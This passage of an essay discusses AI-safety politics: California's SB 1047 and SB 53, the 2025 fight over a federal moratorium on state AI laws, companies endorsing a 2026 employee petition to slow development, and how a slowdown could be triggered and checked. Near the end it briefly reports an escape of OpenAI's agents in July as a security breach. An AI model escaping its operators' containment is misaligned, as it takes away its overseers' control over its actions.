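People working on a bill have to choose wording that will have consequences. Fifteen months after Altman signed the statement on extinction, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which Hinton and Bengio supported and the Center for AI Safety's campaigning arm co-sponsored. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a panel of experts for advice. Scott Wiener drew on their report for the narrower SB 53, which Anthropic and several safety groups backed. That law settled what large developers must disclose, but not the harder question of when they must stop.

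Safety advocates have cooperated best against a common threat, as Staggenborg would predict. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Amodei and the Future of Life Institute objected, and so did 40 state attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians worried about copyright. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Like the pure-food campaigners, the opponents didn't need to agree on their reasons. They also didn't need to stay together afterwards. That December President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and opponents had no similar vote in which to defeat it.

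### The companies come round to slowing down

OpenAI and Anthropic have endorsed their employees' July 2026 petition, so they no longer disagree in public with the campaigners about whether AI might need to slow down. The endorsements also weaken Connor Leahy's 2023 complaint that insiders hid such views to seem reasonable.

People want to slow AI development for different reasons. Altman said on a podcast that companies might have to pace development to allow "society to harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared what is coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that people must coordinate "to survive". A few months might be enough for hospitals and banks to repair their software, but MIRI would expect solving alignment first to take decades. Altman and Gao can both endorse "pacing", just as both camps of tobacco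 campaigners could oppose "immunity".

The dispute has therefore changed subject more than it has narrowed. Advocates now argue about how long a slowdown should last, what should trigger it, who should check it and whether the law should require it. The companies and the campaigners are far apart on these questions. Amodei has delayed a training run but still calls a pause undesirable, and OpenAI has lobbied against compulsory audits.

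These are better questions than whether the other side is lying, because the answers can go into a law or a contract. A company could publish a list of events that would make it stop, and name outsiders to judge whether those events had happened. It could also try Geoffrey Irving's temporary pause, which would show how rivals respond without anyone having to settle the argument first.

The current agreement may not last. Altman said the escape of OpenAI's agents in July was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that feeling may fade if a year passes without another. Axios estimated that about 40% of the American stock market depended on enthusiasm for AI that month, so a slowdown that investors took seriously would be expensive. A bill that specified a date or a limit on computing power would show who still supported slowing down despite the expense. Congress could also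 endorse a slowdown "when and how" negotiators see fit, as the House did with the nuclear freeze in 1983, and nearly everyone could support that.
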